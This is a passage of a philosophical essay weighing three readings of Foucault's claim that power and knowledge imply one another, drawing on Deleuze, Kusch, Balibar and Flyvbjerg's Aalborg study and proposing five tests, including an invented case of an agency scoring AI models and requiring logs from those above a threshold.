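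Alcoff (2011) complains that critical social theorists have become very good at describing the "interconnections and interdependencies" of power and knowledge, but have mostly given up normative epistemology, the study of what people ought to believe and why. A historian can show in detail how doctors gained authority over the nursery without learning whether masturbation causes consumption, which requires studying the disease itself. Alcoff's version allows for both inquiries, though it does not explain why either power or knowledge should depend on the other.

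Rouse emphasises change. In his essay *Power/knowledge* (not the handbook chapter of the same name), he describes how new forms of power and knowledge emerged together in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He also tries to answer critics who say Foucault leaves himself no position from which to criticise modern power. According to Martens, in *Review of The Cambridge Companion to Foucault*, Rouse thinks Foucault can escape this difficulty if we understand both power and knowledge "as dynamic". Martens thinks the objection remains strong.

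Rouse's version fits the rule of continual variations and the story of the parents who came under suspicion. But if power and knowledge are both always changing, a historian has to say which power relation, at what date, affected which later piece of knowledge, and not just that power conditions knowledge.

Deleuze offers the most detailed account of why power and knowledge depend on each other. In his lecture of 25 February 1986 (*Seminar on Foucault, 1985-1986*, 2022), he argues that they differ in kind, that each presupposes the other, and that power has primacy.

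Deleuze's argument that power and knowledge differ in kind starts from what disciplinary power would be if we could isolate it. It would be the power "to impose any task whatever on a limited multiplicity", that is, to make some small group of people do something. In practice, we meet power only in specific forms, such as teachers educating children or guards punishing prisoners. Specifying the task and the people already involves knowledge, so we only ever experience mixtures of the two. Deleuze thinks a philosopher can still separate them, much as a mathematician gives a point's horizontal and vertical positions as separate numbers.

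Deleuze argues that power and knowledge presuppose each other for different reasons. Knowledge would have nothing to put into effect without power relations, and its categories would be "empty forms". Without knowledge, power would be fleeting and could not be repeated. Both points are illuminating, but neither is quite what Foucault asserted in 1975. Purkyně's nine fingerprint patterns were something like empty forms for decades, until the police found a use for them. But they described fingerprints accurately, so they were already knowledge.

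The claim of primacy is harder to defend. Deleuze calls power the "immanent cause" of knowledge, a cause that exists only in its effects. He gives the same answer to a student who asked whether two such different things would need a third to connect them. He explains the idea with mathematics that a weather map can illustrate. Arrows show the wind at every place, and a few points are special, such as the still centre of a storm. A drifting balloon traces a curve that passes among these points. Power corresponds to the special points, and knowledge to the curve that links them in a stable line.

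The image shows how power and knowledge differ, but not that power has primacy. On the map, the wind determines both the still points and the balloon's path, so neither causes the other. Mathematicians even classify still points by how the curves behave near them. In his January lecture Deleuze compares power with Kant's practical reason, which guides action and which Kant placed above theoretical reason, but this comparison does not establish anything about prisons. Foucault's rule of immanence uses the word "conversely" to state that the dependence runs both ways. Deleuze told his students that he was emphasising the difference between power and knowledge, whereas Foucault had emphasised that neither exists apart from the other.

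Deleuze also uses a wider notion of power than Foucault did in 1982. For Deleuze, a power relation is simply a relation of forces, and he counts the relation between letters and fingers on a French typewriter keyboard as one. Foucault's 1982 notion requires free subjects who might refuse, and a typist's fingers are not free subjects. The mutual-conditioning reading can keep Deleuze's reasons for thinking that power and knowledge depend on each other without treating power as primary.

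### A mathematician working alone

The hardest case for *no knowledge without power* is someone who learns something important with almost no help. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920) comes close to being such a person. As a teenager in Kumbakonam, he got a copy of George Carr's *Synopsis*, a list of several thousand mathematical results with little proof. He lost his college scholarship because he neglected every other subject, and for years he filled notebooks with discoveries that hardly anyone around him could follow.

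Even Ramanujan depended on an institution. Carr was a private tutor who prepared students for the Cambridge mathematics examination, and his book grew out of that work. So a practice of ranking young men at an English university contributed to what Ramanujan knew, but only as a cause. An amateur with no pupils might have compiled a similar book, and nothing about Cambridge helps make a theorem about whole numbers true or even forms part of its meaning.

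The other half of the conditional, that knowledge constitutes power relations, is harder to defend. While the notebooks stayed in India, they gave nobody any noticeable influence over anyone. That changed after 1913, when Ramanujan wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy, who brought him to England and helped to publish his results. Foucault's claim is therefore false of the notebooks, unless he classes them, like the castaway's sight of the rain, as connaissance rather than savoir. In that case, the thesis doesn't cover individual discoveries.

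Kusch concedes that the relation does not hold in every possible world. Angels with an interest in science could know things without any power relations, and so could people who received all their knowledge by divine revelation. He claims only that the relation is "socially necessary", which means that it holds for beings like us, who compete for scarce resources and often have to choose between theories when the evidence does not settle the matter. (Ramanujan said that his family's goddess showed him formulas in dreams, but he also had Carr's book.)

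### A conqueror who knows nothing

The hard case for *no power without knowledge* is a conqueror who knows nothing about the people he has defeated. Kusch points out that nobody can coerce others in complete ignorance, since even a robber needs a rough idea of how much his victim values what he threatens. A conqueror who doesn't speak the local language still knows that villagers would rather hand over their grain than see their houses burn. But this is only ordinary connaissance. Raiders who take the grain and sail away have exercised power, because the villagers could have refused or fled, but no field of knowledge has formed.

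Deleuze's point about instability applies to the raiders, whose power ends when they leave. If they want grain every autumn, they will need to know how many villages there are, how much each can spare and who is hiding some. William of Normandy conquered England in 1066 and at first taxed it using assessments that English kings' officials had drawn up. Twenty years later his commissioners compiled the Domesday survey, which recorded who held each estate and what it was worth. William's power depended on a body of knowledge throughout, though for the first two decades he relied mostly on what the English had compiled before the conquest.

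This suggests a weaker claim, that there is no *lasting and extensive* power without a field of knowledge. This claim is plausible, and historians can test it. The word "extensive" is needed because a gang can extort money from a street of shopkeepers for years without a field of knowledge. Somebody in the gang remembers who has paid, but if a gangster's memory of twelve shops counts as a field of knowledge, almost anything would.

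### How could either begin?

Power and knowledge could each need the other and still have started if each is a constitutive condition of the other, because constitutive conditions can begin together. Nobody had to invent checkmate before chess, or the other way round. The prison file and the delinquent could also have taken shape together, as officials gradually added more about a man's life to the record of his crime.

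Causal conditions do raise the problem, since a cause comes before its effect. But a power relation need not depend on the knowledge it later produces. Foucault's history of confession is a good example. Priests at first asked penitents mainly about relations between people, such as adultery or sex with a relative whom the Church forbade them to marry. These questions served an older system of marriage and kinship, which had its own rules and experts. Confessors only later widened their questions in the way that led to the sciences of sexuality. Neither the priests' authority nor their skill in asking questions came from those sciences.

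The familiar comparison is with hens and eggs, and it also shows a drawback of this answer. The first hen hatched from an egg laid by a bird that was not quite a hen, so "every hen's egg comes from a hen" must either have an exception or be vague. Savoir also had a beginning. Human beings influenced one another long before they had organised fields of knowledge, and under Foucault's 1982 definition this influence was already power. *No power without knowledge* can't have been true of those early people, though it may well have become true later, in societies with writing, officials and taxes.

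### Doesn't everything have social conditions?

A sceptic might accept all this but object that, if the thesis is only that knowledge has social conditions, it is true but too obvious to need a book. Hospitals need cooks as well as doctors, and physicists can't work without food, but nobody pairs food with knowledge as Foucault pairs power with it.

Kusch answers a related complaint, that it is trivial to say that power is everywhere, by recalling what people in Paris believed in the 1970s. The Marxist theorist Nicos Poulantzas reserved the word *pouvoir* for the power of one class over another, and used *puissance* for relations between individuals, which he thought politically irrelevant. When Foucault said that *pouvoir* was everywhere, he contradicted an influential view. This shows that the claim was informative at the time, but not that it is informative to people who have never been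 tempted by Poulantzas's distinction.

Kusch's formulation of the link between power and science also fails to settle the question. He says that scientific knowledge "as we know it" would not exist if scientific communities were not networks of power relations. But scientific knowledge as we know it would not exist without printing or glass either. To be worth stating, the claim has to be that power affects the content of a science, not only that science depends on power.

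Kusch argues for this stronger claim as follows. Evidence often leaves scientists with a choice between several theories or lines of research. They choose according to their interests, these are interests in power, and so power helps to determine what becomes knowledge. The weak step is the one about interests. Some scientists do favour a theory because it discredits a rival or pleases a government, and Kusch can point to case studies in which they did. But a scientist may also prefer a theory because it is simpler, or because it is the only one she knows how to test. The case studies show only that power sometimes settles a choice the evidence leaves open.

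Kusch's best example is the chemist Robert Boyle, whose air pump experiments in seventeenth-century England Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer describe in *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985). Kusch uses their book to list what Boyle's circle required of anyone who wanted to take part. Participants had to treat the pump as airtight for practical purposes, set aside questions that no experiment could answer, and accept lawyers and priests, but not peasants, as witnesses. These rules affected which questions natural philosophers asked and whose reports they believed. They had less effect on the answers, since schoolchildren whose ancestors Boyle would have turned away as witnesses now repeat his measurements of air and get the same result.

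## Reading the claim as correlation

On the correlation reading, Foucault's thesis is that particular forms of power are connected with particular bodies of knowledge at certain places and times. The rules of Boyle's circle, for example, linked the two among a small group of people in seventeenth-century England. Historians try to work out how each connection arose and what it did, without assuming that every power relation has a field of knowledge or that every field of knowledge has a power relation. This is the weakest of the three readings, because it could be true even if both of Foucault's "no … without" sentences were false.

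### Correlative and correlated

The word "correlative" in the 1975 paragraph does not support this reading, though it seems to. Two things are correlative when neither makes sense without the other, like the debtor and creditor created by a single loan. Lorenzini (2020) uses the word this way in *Anarcheology and the Emergence of the Alethurgic Subject* when he asks whether two of Foucault's later projects are correlative, "such that one can only be understood in light of the other".

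Statistical correlation is much looser than the relation between debtor and creditor. Height and weight are correlated because taller people tend to weigh more, but some tall people are very light. A researcher has to measure many people to discover this, but can see from a single loan how debtors and creditors are related. When Foucault writes that there is no power relation without "the correlative constitution of a field of ...", he means that the two arise together as a pair, which is much closer to mutual conditioning than to statistical correlation.

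Foucault never tried to show a statistical correlation. To do so, he would have needed a list of, say, a hundred institutions, including some that controlled people without studying them and some that studied people without controlling them. Instead, he chose cases where he had already noticed a connection. We therefore can't learn from his histories how common such connections are, but the correlation reading is only that they exist and that they differ.

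### No general law

The best evidence for the correlation reading comes from Foucault's 1983 interview with Raulet, available in English in *Politics, Philosophy, Culture* (Foucault, 1988). Foucault says that ways of reasoning pass back and forth between knowledge, technique and the government of people. He finds "multiple, compact interconnection, but no isomorphism". Two things are isomorphic if they have the same structure. An army may order its doctors to record every soldier's fever, and the doctors may learn a great deal from the records. But their list of fevers will not have the same structure as the army's chain of command, so anyone who wants to know what the doctors learned has to read what they wrote.

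Raulet then asked whether this was true of all periods. Foucault answered that there is "no general law indicating the types of relation" between forms of reasoning and procedures of domination. His answer is ambiguous, although it sounds like a statement of the correlation reading. Power and knowledge might always be related, but in a different way each time, just as everybody dies but no general law determines what they die of. That would be enough for the mutual-conditioning reading.

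Other remarks in the interview make it less likely that Foucault wanted a law of any kind. He says he is not constructing a theory of "Power" and that power "as an autonomous question" does not interest him. He had taken it up because he wanted to explain how people came to tell the truth about themselves, for instance as mad or as criminal, and existing accounts of power did not help. But people often make general claims about things that are not their main interest, and Foucault may have done so in 1975.

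He also gives a political reason for caring about particular cases. Forms of reasoning that seem necessary have grown out of accidents and human practices, so people can unmake them, "as long as we know how it was that they were made". A patients' group that wants to change how a hospital uses diagnoses will learn more from the history of that practice than from a general law about power and knowledge. Still, someone who believes in such a law could agree. Under the law, the hospital's power and knowledge must be linked in some way, but the patients could try to replace a bad link with a better one.

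### "What Is Critique?"

Foucault discussed his method most fully in "What Is Critique?", a lecture he gave to the French Society of Philosophy on 27 May 1978. It appears in English in *The Politics of Truth* (Foucault, 2007). He says most philosophers since Kant who worried about knowledge's effects on people asked whether the knowledge was legitimate, meaning what false idea it had of itself and what domination this led to. He proposes to start from power instead and calls his procedure "eventualization".

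A historian who follows it begins with a group of practices and ideas in which coercion and knowledge seem connected. The historian establishes the connection "in a totally empirical and temporary way", without first deciding whether the knowledge was true, and then asks what made the arrangement acceptable to people at the time and what made it hard to accept. Foucault's examples now look natural, but it was not obvious that madness should be treated as mental illness, or that punishment should mean prison and its discipline.

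The historian then tries to explain how this particular arrangement came about. Foucault insists that he still looks for causes. He rejects only explanations that trace everything back to one deep source, such as the economy or population growth, and make the result look inevitable. He prefers to find many causes of different kinds, including people's decisions, which always leave some uncertainty. Modern psychiatry would then be the effect of many things that might not have come together.

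In this procedure, *savoir* still means what counts as knowledge in a field at a given time, while *pouvoir* covers particular mechanisms that seem likely to bring about certain behaviour or talk. Both words have only "a methodological function", and Foucault calls knowledge and power "only an analytical grid". He warns his audience never to think that there is *one* knowledge or *one* power, or, worse, that either acts by itself.

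If he had stopped there, the case for the correlation reading would be very strong. But he adds that nothing can be an element of knowledge unless it follows the rules of, for example, a scientific discourse of its time, and can also coerce people or at least give them an incentive. Conversely, nothing can work as a mechanism of power unless its procedures and aims "can be validated in more or less coherent systems of knowledge". These two claims are as general as the ones he made in 1975.

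A defender of the correlation reading can answer that Foucault's statements about power and knowledge are rules for using the grid. In double-entry bookkeeping, accountants record every transaction twice, once as a debit and once as a credit, because the method requires it and not because they discovered the pattern by studying trade. The method is useful because the finished accounts may show something nobody knew, such as that the firm is bankrupt. Likewise, Foucault may be telling historians to make two entries for everything they study, one under power and one under knowledge. This is a reasonable way to interpret the lecture, but if the method requires both entries, the fact that a historian always makes both is no evidence that power and knowledge always go together.

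The discussion after the lecture is harder to reconcile with the correlation reading. The philosopher Henri Birault asked whether knowledge and power might have a common essence, so that each was "down deep" the other. Foucault replied "Absolutely", and said that knowledge has to exercise a power to function as knowledge and that even putting someone to death requires some *savoir-faire*, or know-how. Another philosopher, Noël Mouloud, suggested that the connection between a science and the powers that use it was important but "contingent". Racists, he said, relied on a false genetics. Foucault replied that he would be thrilled if Mouloud could prove that a good science, free of "nasty power", can be separated from its bad uses.

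Foucault was clearly sceptical of Mouloud's view, but that view was not the correlation reading. Mouloud thought that power affects mainly how people use science, whereas on the correlation reading it can also affect what scientists study and whom they believe, though not in every case. Foucault's reply to Birault is more damaging to the correlation reading because he seems to endorse a general connection, though he was speaking without notes and may have been polite to a colleague. But his example makes that connection rather empty, since an executioner who knows how to swing an axe has a skill, not a field of knowledge. If such a skill is enough, then knowing how to row is all it takes to make *no power without knowledge* true of the raiders who took the villagers' grain.

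### Nominalism

*Nominalism* is the view that only particular things exist, and that a general word such as "horse" is just a name for many particular horses. In *The History of Sexuality*, Foucault says we have to be nominalists about power, because "power" is a name for a complicated situation in a particular society. In a conference paper on Foucault and Marx, the French philosopher Étienne Balibar explains why Foucault needed this idea (in *Michel Foucault, philosopher*, Machado, Lebrun and colleagues, 1992).

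In *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault asked whether it was surprising that prisons resemble factories, schools, barracks and hospitals, which all resemble prisons. Balibar thinks this came close to an old mistake, the belief that each part of a society is a small copy of the whole. On that view, a historian who understood the prison would already understand the school. Balibar argues that Foucault abandoned this idea in *The History of Sexuality*, where the family matters because it differs from the state. After that, Foucault no longer saw a single practice of power, only practices, each with its own techniques. Foucault made much the same point in his remark to Raulet about "no isomorphism".

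Nominalism counts against the grander versions of the identity reading. If there is no single thing called Power and no single thing called Knowledge, they can't be the same thing. But nominalism does not settle which of the other two readings is right. A nominalist can say that every horse has a heart without believing in a universal Horse apart from individual horses, and can likewise say that every power relation has its own field of knowledge. Whether that is true depends on the power relations themselves.

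Balibar also doubts that nominalism can do everything Foucault wanted. A rule against abstractions holds a question "in check" without answering it, and there is more than one way to follow the rule. Balibar imagines Marx replying that he, not Foucault, is the more thorough nominalist. On this argument, Foucault breaks up "power" into particular relations but still talks about "bodies" that discipline acts on, although a worker's body is partly what it is because of the worker's class. The argument could be extended to knowledge, since "psychiatry" is also a general word for thousands of doctors who often disagreed. A historian has to stop dividing things up somewhere, and the stopping point may determine which links appear.

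### The emperor's ceiling

Foucault began to change the terms of the thesis in his lecture of 9 January 1980, translated by a blogger in *foucault on government of living jan 9* (Foucault, 2014). The lecture starts with Septimius Severus, a soldier from Leptis Magna, in North Africa, who seized power by force and ruled as Roman emperor from 193 to 211. Severus had the stars of his birth painted on the ceiling of the room where he gave judgment, so that his sentences and his reign would seem to belong to the order of the world. He kept the part of the sky that showed the hour of his death in his own chamber, where almost nobody could see it.

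Foucault thinks the obvious explanation for the link between power and knowledge, that rulers need to know what they govern, does not explain the stars on Severus's ceiling. He admits that he has often given this explanation himself. The stars displayed a truth but did not help Severus decide cases, and he had excellent jurists, including Ulpian, for that. Foucault invents the word "alethurgy", from a rare Greek word for "truthful", for all the ways people bring out something as true, including rituals, oracles and divination as well as science. He adds that kings and princes still kept astrologers at court in the early seventeenth century.

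In the same lecture, as Lorenzini reports on a Columbia Law School blog, Foucault says he would like to "get rid" of power-knowledge. He wanted to replace it with the idea of government by the truth. "Government" now includes how people guide themselves as well as others, and "truth" covers much more than *savoir*. The change let him study practices such as Christian confession, in which people are governed partly by having to tell the truth about themselves.

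In the lecture, Foucault changes the terms of the claim but keeps its generality. He now says that there is "no exercise of power without something like alethurgy", which has the same "no … without" form as before, although he softens the claim in places with phrases such as "most likely". The lecture therefore does not support the conclusion that he had given up the thesis. The ceiling is also consistent with what he wrote in 1975. Roman astrologers had categories, tables and methods of calculation that many people accepted as knowledge, so astrology was a savoir even though it was false. The ceiling does show that rulers may want knowledge for reasons other than its practical use.

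Lorenzini thinks the new terms clarify and widen Foucault's earlier work without breaking with it. Harcourt agrees in Columbia Law School's *On the Government of the Living*, his introduction to the course. He says Foucault added the study of the subject to knowledge and power as a third dimension, "Not as a replacement". In *Christian Art of Being Governed*, Gordon complains more generally about the "ill-judged invention of a 'final Foucault'", which he thinks has led to much tendentious interpretation. They are probably right about continuity, since in 1983 Foucault was still telling Raulet that the relation between power and knowledge was his problem.

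Foucault was willing to put "power-knowledge" aside when it no longer helped him, which fits the idea that it was a research tool. But this does not show that he only ever meant it as a tool, because people also reword claims that they still believe.

### Can a method be wrong?

The main objection to the correlation reading is that it gives Foucault a much weaker claim than the one he wrote. He wrote that power and knowledge "directly imply one another", which is stronger than saying that they are often found together. Someone who had found only that smoke and fire often occur together would not write that there is *no* smoke without fire. The correlation reading therefore has to treat the most famous sentences of the thesis as exaggerations, or as instructions worded as statements of fact.

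There are some grounds for treating them as instructions. The paragraph of 1975 comes in a chapter where Foucault explains how he will study punishment, and in 1972 he had called an earlier version a "working hypothesis". In *The Subject and Power* he says that a theory can't be the basis for analytical work because it "assumes a prior objectification", meaning that it fixes the object of study in advance. He wanted concepts that he could revise as he worked. But someone who adopts a working hypothesis still expects to find out whether it holds.

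If the thesis is purely a method, critics can also complain that Foucault has put it beyond criticism. "Look for power relations wherever you find a field of knowledge" is advice, which is neither true nor false, so finding a field without power relations would not refute it.

A method is neither true nor false, but we can judge it by what it helps us find. A good metal detector beeps over coins and not over bare sand. By this standard, Foucault's method has had some success. It led him to compare two uses of the hospital and conclude that similar forms of power had produced a doubtful psychiatry and a promising medicine. He could not have found that difference with a method that always led to the same conclusion.

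Foucault's work on sexuality is a more doubtful case. In another paper from the same conference, the psychoanalyst Jacques-Alain Miller describes how Foucault defined his subject by grouping together everything that involved talking about sex, from confession to psychoanalysis. Foucault at first dated the beginning of this arrangement to the eighteenth century. But he kept finding the same feature earlier, in the seventeenth century and in the confessional after the Council of Trent, and he eventually went back to the Greeks and Romans. Miller thinks this wrecked the neat historical breaks on which Foucault's method had relied, and he admires Foucault for following the evidence anyway. Foucault deserves credit for changing his dates, but talk about sex is so common that a historian could probably find it in any society with written records, so the method may have picked out a pattern of no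 historical significance.

The reply therefore works only if a historian using the method could find, and would report, a place with power but no field of knowledge, or a field of knowledge on which power had no noticeable effect. No historian will find either case if skill with an axe counts as knowledge and any incentive counts as power. With narrower definitions, the correlation reading describes Foucault's practice as a historian better than either of the other readings, though it remains a poor paraphrase of what he wrote in 1975.

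| Reading | What it asserts | Best text | Hardest problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Power and knowledge are one thing, or one reduces to the other | "Truth is already power" ("Truth and Power") | A bluff can give someone power without the knowledge he claims to have |
| Mutual conditioning | Power and knowledge differ, but each is a condition of the other | They "directly imply one another" (*Discipline and Punish*) | Raiders can have power without a field of knowledge, and number theory may owe nothing but its funding and its gatekeepers to power |
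| Correlation | Power and knowledge are linked in particular historical cases, under no general law | They are "only an analytical grid" ("What Is Critique?") | Foucault kept making general "no … without" claims, even in that lecture |

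## What would count as evidence

With broad enough definitions, the power-knowledge thesis fits anything that happens. Suppose a ministry collects figures on child poverty. An admirer of Foucault can say that it is governing through knowledge if it publishes them, controlling what people know if it hides them, and deciding what counts as knowledge if it ignores them. Since the admirer can explain any of these choices, the one the ministry actually makes is no evidence for the thesis.

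*Ideal Theory, Real Rationality* (Flyvbjerg 2000) argues that researchers have to examine "the case at hand" to find out whether reason can be separated from power, rather than assume an answer in advance. Flyvbjerg is criticising Habermas, who in his view builds a theory on the assumption that people can reason together free of power. The rule applies equally to Foucault's "no … without" sentences. Anyone who wants to test them has to decide beforehand what would count against them, and the answer is different for each of the three readings.

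### What each reading leads us to expect

If power and knowledge are the same thing, nobody can gain one without the other. One person who gains power without learning anything, like the bluffing blackmailer, is enough to refute strict identity. Evidence against reduction would be a case where what powerful people get everyone to accept differs from what is true. A government might convince a whole country for ten years that a dam is safe. If the dam then bursts because of a crack that was there from the start, a reductionist has to say that it was safe until people changed their minds about it.

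If power and knowledge are conditions of each other, removing one should disable the other. Historians can't run this experiment, but wars and reforms sometimes create similar conditions. In March 1943 members of the Dutch resistance set fire to Amsterdam's population register, which the German occupiers used to detect forged identity cards. The resisters expected this to make it harder for the Germans to catch people, but soldiers could still close off a street and arrest everyone in it. Defenders of the mutual-conditioning reading therefore have to specify which power a body of knowledge supports. In this case the register supported identity checks, so burning it should disable those checks but not the army.

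Canada provided a test in the other direction in 2011, when its government replaced a compulsory census questionnaire with a voluntary one. The response rate fell from about 94% to about 69%, and the statistics office withheld the results for more than a thousand small places. Without the legal power to demand answers, officials learned less, but still a good deal, because most households answered anyway. A new government made the questionnaire compulsory again in 2016.

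If the condition is constitutive, removing it should have an immediate effect. A warden, for example, can't treat a man *as* an incorrigible delinquent the day after the prison abolishes the category. If the condition is causal, the effect may take years, because old figures stay useful for a while. Researchers should say beforehand how long they expect the effect to take, or they can always claim that it is still to come.

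If the correlation reading is right, the links between power and knowledge should differ from site to site, and some sites should have none. A school's tests might decide which children move up a class, while an observatory's star tables might only impress the king who paid for them. Sites without a link therefore don't count against this reading. Finding the same link everywhere would, because it would suggest a general law, and so would finding that the links disappeared once historians allowed for other explanations.

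### Four rival explanations

Historians who find power and knowledge together in a hospital or a ministry need further evidence for Foucault's thesis, because at least four other explanations would also lead us to expect the two together.

In Bacon's model, people with power use knowledge as a tool, as a general does when he buys a map to move his army. To show more than this, a historian needs evidence that the power relation affected what the mapmakers looked for or how they classified it.

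Another possibility is that funders buy conclusions. A brewery that pays for research on beer and heart disease may get the answer it wants by hiring sympathetic researchers or burying unwelcome results. This is a real problem, but not the one Foucault mainly had in mind. *Foucault's Elephant*, in Philosophy Now, explains that he did not think power generally imposes beliefs from outside, as a state might when it dictates to scientists. Changing the funder can help separate the two explanations. If a temperance society pays for the same study and gets the opposite answer, money probably explains the difference. But it does not explain the definition of "heavy drinker" if both teams use the one that doctors worked out in their clinics.

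People may also be showing *ordinary deference to competence*. A ship's captain follows a harbour pilot's directions because the pilot knows where the rocks are. This is a power relation under Foucault's 1982 definition, so someone who favours this explanation can accept that power is present. But the pilot learned about the rocks before directing the ship, and would know just as much if the captain refused to listen. If deference is the right explanation, we should expect authority to follow skill, and pilots who run ships aground to lose their work. It does not explain well why some experts keep their authority after repeated mistakes.

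Finally, power and knowledge may have a *common cause*. When cholera threatened Britain in 1831, the government set up a Board of Health, and doctors were soon counting the dead. The disease led to both, and neither need have caused the other. For any science that studies a danger, this is probably the hardest rival explanation to rule out, since a danger that really is growing will attract both researchers and people with the authority to act. If a common cause is the whole explanation, the research and the authority should both shrink when the danger does.

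All four explanations and the power-knowledge thesis can be true of the same case. The question is whether the four explanations leave anything for the thesis to explain.

### Five tests

A practice passes the *category test* if it creates the category it studies. A stranger could pick out the avalanches on a hundred hillsides after a snowstorm, but could not pick out the "delinquents" among a hundred convicts without the prison's files. Passing the test counts against the tool explanation, because the knowledge did not exist to be used before the practice began.

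The *consequence test* is whether the results change who may do what. We can check this by considering what would have happened if the results had been the opposite. If a school would have expelled a boy whatever his score, the examination made no difference to his expulsion. Most institutions that examine people will pass this test, but so will the general with the map, so it does little to exclude the rivals.

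The *access test* is whether that authority yields data that nobody else could get. For example, a prison doctor can measure every inmate, which an equally skilled outside doctor can't do. Passing counts against deference as the whole explanation, because competence alone doesn't get anyone into the cells. The compulsory Canadian census passes only in part, since a voluntary survey got most of the same answers.

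In the *variation test*, researchers check whether knowledge differs where authority differs. It is the best check on a common cause, because they can look for places that face the same danger. For example, two ports might trade with the same fever-stricken cities, but only one has the authority to detain ships. If doctors in both ports write much the same things about fever, that authority made little difference. It probably mattered if doctors in one port work out how long a fever takes to appear, because they can watch detained crews for forty days, while doctors in the other write only about sick townspeople.

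Without such comparisons, a historian may even get the direction of a link wrong. David Laitin's *The Perestroikan Challenge to Social Science* (2003) gives an example from research on civil war. The anthropologist Stanley Tambiah, a Tamil from Sri Lanka, traced the country's war partly to a 1956 law that made Sinhala the only official language and threatened the careers of educated Tamils. But Laitin reports that when researchers compared many countries, those with worse language grievances were no more likely to have civil wars, and in most versions of the analysis they were less likely to. He suggests that the law led angry Tamils to bargain with government departments instead of turning to guerrilla warfare. Whether or not Laitin is right about Sri Lanka, a historian who knows one asylum very well is in the same position as Tambiah.

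In the *failure test*, researchers look for cases where the link fails, either authority that gives rise to no field of knowledge or a field of knowledge in which authority played no part. They need to define their terms first and then look where the link seems most likely to fail. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, describes a clinic that wanted to know whether industrial solvents cause brain damage. It studied a workplace that followed every safety rule, because if workers were being harmed there, workers in more careless places probably were too.

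Number theory is a hard case for the power-knowledge thesis, as that careful workplace was in the earlier example. Finding a link between power and knowledge in psychiatry, Foucault's easy case, is only weak evidence that the link exists in other sciences, though failing to find it there would have been strong evidence against it. Flyvbjerg also recalls Darwin's rule of immediately writing down any fact that went against his conclusions, because Darwin had noticed that he forgot such facts sooner than favourable ones.

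### An invented example

In an invented case, a government agency tests how well 20 AI models can break into computer networks and scores each from 0 to 100. Five score above 60, a threshold the agency chose. The law requires the developers of those five to hand over logs of what users asked for and what the models did. The next year's research on AI risk is based on these logs, and its main finding is that 3 in every 1,000 sessions with "high-risk models" involve an attempted break-in. Nobody outside the companies has logs from the other 15 models.

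| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Passes in part | The models differed in skill before anyone tested them, but the agency created the class of "high-risk models" by choosing a threshold |
| Consequence | Passes | A developer whose model scores 61 must hand over its logs, and one whose model scores 59 may keep them |
| Access | Passes | Each developer can read its own logs, but only the agency's legal power lets outsiders compare all five sets |
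| Variation | Passes in part | Researchers know much more about the models just above the threshold than about those just below it |
| Failure | Not yet tried | Nobody has asked the other 15 developers whether they would share their logs voluntarily |

The rate depends on which models the agency classes as high-risk. Suppose four of the other models scored between 50 and 60 and, unknown to the researchers, only 1 in 1,000 of their sessions involved an attempted break-in. If the agency had set the threshold at 50, it would have classed nine models as high-risk. Assuming people used all nine equally, the rate would have been (5 × 3 + 4 × 1) ÷ 9, or about 2.1 per 1,000, instead of 3. Both figures are correct, but they describe different groups, and an official's decision determined which group the researchers could study.

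Comparing models near the threshold also partly answers the common-cause explanation. A growing danger may well explain why the agency exists and why researchers want the logs. But a model that scores 61 is hardly more dangerous than one that scores 59, so danger can't explain why researchers have thousands of sessions from the first and none from the second. This shows only that authority affects how much researchers know. To find out whether it affects what they conclude, someone would have to look at a country that runs the same tests but can't demand logs. Scientists there might study the models in laboratories and reach the same view of the danger.

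The tool explanation is incomplete, because the agency's use of one year's results produced the next year's data. Deference may explain why legislators let the agency choose the threshold and why readers trust the study, but it doesn't explain why a developer who thinks the test is worthless still has to hand over its logs. Nothing in the example counts against the possibility that funders bought the conclusions. If the agency's budget grows with the number of dangerous models it finds, the agency has a reason to set the threshold low. A first step would be to let a team with different funding analyse the same logs and see whether it also arrives at 3 per 1,000.

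The example counts against strict identity, since the agency learned the scores of all 20 models but gained new power over only five developers. It fits mutual conditioning much better. A court could test this by suspending the duty to hand over logs, after which the research should stop unless developers volunteer them. Even if it did, that would only link one law to one body of research, which is also all the correlation reading requires.

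### Flyvbjerg in Aalborg

Flyvbjerg's *Rationality and Power* (English edition 1998) is a useful model of fieldwork, partly because he has been open about what went wrong. It concerns a plan to restrict cars in the old centre of Aalborg, Denmark. According to Gasper's (2000) review, Flyvbjerg did most of the research in the mid-1980s, concentrated on the events of 1978–83, and told the story through the recollections of the main participants.

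Flyvbjerg chose Aalborg because rational planning seemed stronger there than anywhere else in Denmark. If planners lost to power in Aalborg, he reasoned, they would probably lose anywhere in the country. Halfway through the study, he discovered that the local Chamber of Industry and Commerce was also much stronger than similar bodies elsewhere. He had not known this at the start because researchers had studied local planning far more than local power. So he could no longer argue that what happened in Aalborg would probably happen everywhere. Aalborg was instead an extreme case, in which both the planners and their opponents were unusually strong.

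The city council approved the plan by a large majority, but the Chamber and its allies had it cut back year after year, until the city kept some measures to help buses, cyclists and pedestrians but almost none to restrict cars. Stewart Clegg reports in *Bent Flyvbjerg*, an appreciation of Flyvbjerg's work, that car traffic, which the plan was supposed to reduce, rose by 8%, and the number of cyclists killed or injured rose by 40%.

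The most revealing evidence concerns shopping. Retailers in the centre argued that they depended on customers who came by car. Gasper reports that when surveys showed these customers' purchases mattered relatively little to the city as a whole, the only local newspaper announced the opposite. The newspaper owned premises in the centre and had its own reasons for wanting cars there. The Chamber and the newspaper also campaigned successfully on the claim that trade in the centre was in serious decline, although spending there had increased during that period.

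Evidence that a claim served somebody's power does not by itself show that it is false, because people can have selfish reasons for saying something true. The claim about declining trade was false because shoppers were spending more, and it would still have been false if a cycling club had made it.

The surveys fail the consequence test because the Chamber got its way even though they contradicted its claims. Flyvbjerg drew a general lesson from episodes like this, which Manage Magazine's *Power Has a Rationality that Rationality Does Not Know* gives as "The greater the power, the less the rationality". At one decisive moment, the Chamber's chairman declared the plan dead, whatever the council had decided. This seems to count against *no power without knowledge*, because the strongest party in the city offered the fewest reasons. People who give no reasons may still know a great deal, and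 the Chamber clearly knew whom to contact, but that is the connaissance of a few well-connected people rather than an organised field of knowledge.

Flyvbjerg also reports a limit to Foucault's thesis. He agrees that power and knowledge are related everywhere, but adds that knowledge has little or no weight in open confrontations, and that reasoned argument has most effect where relations between the parties are stable. A researcher who only wanted to confirm Foucault would probably have missed this.

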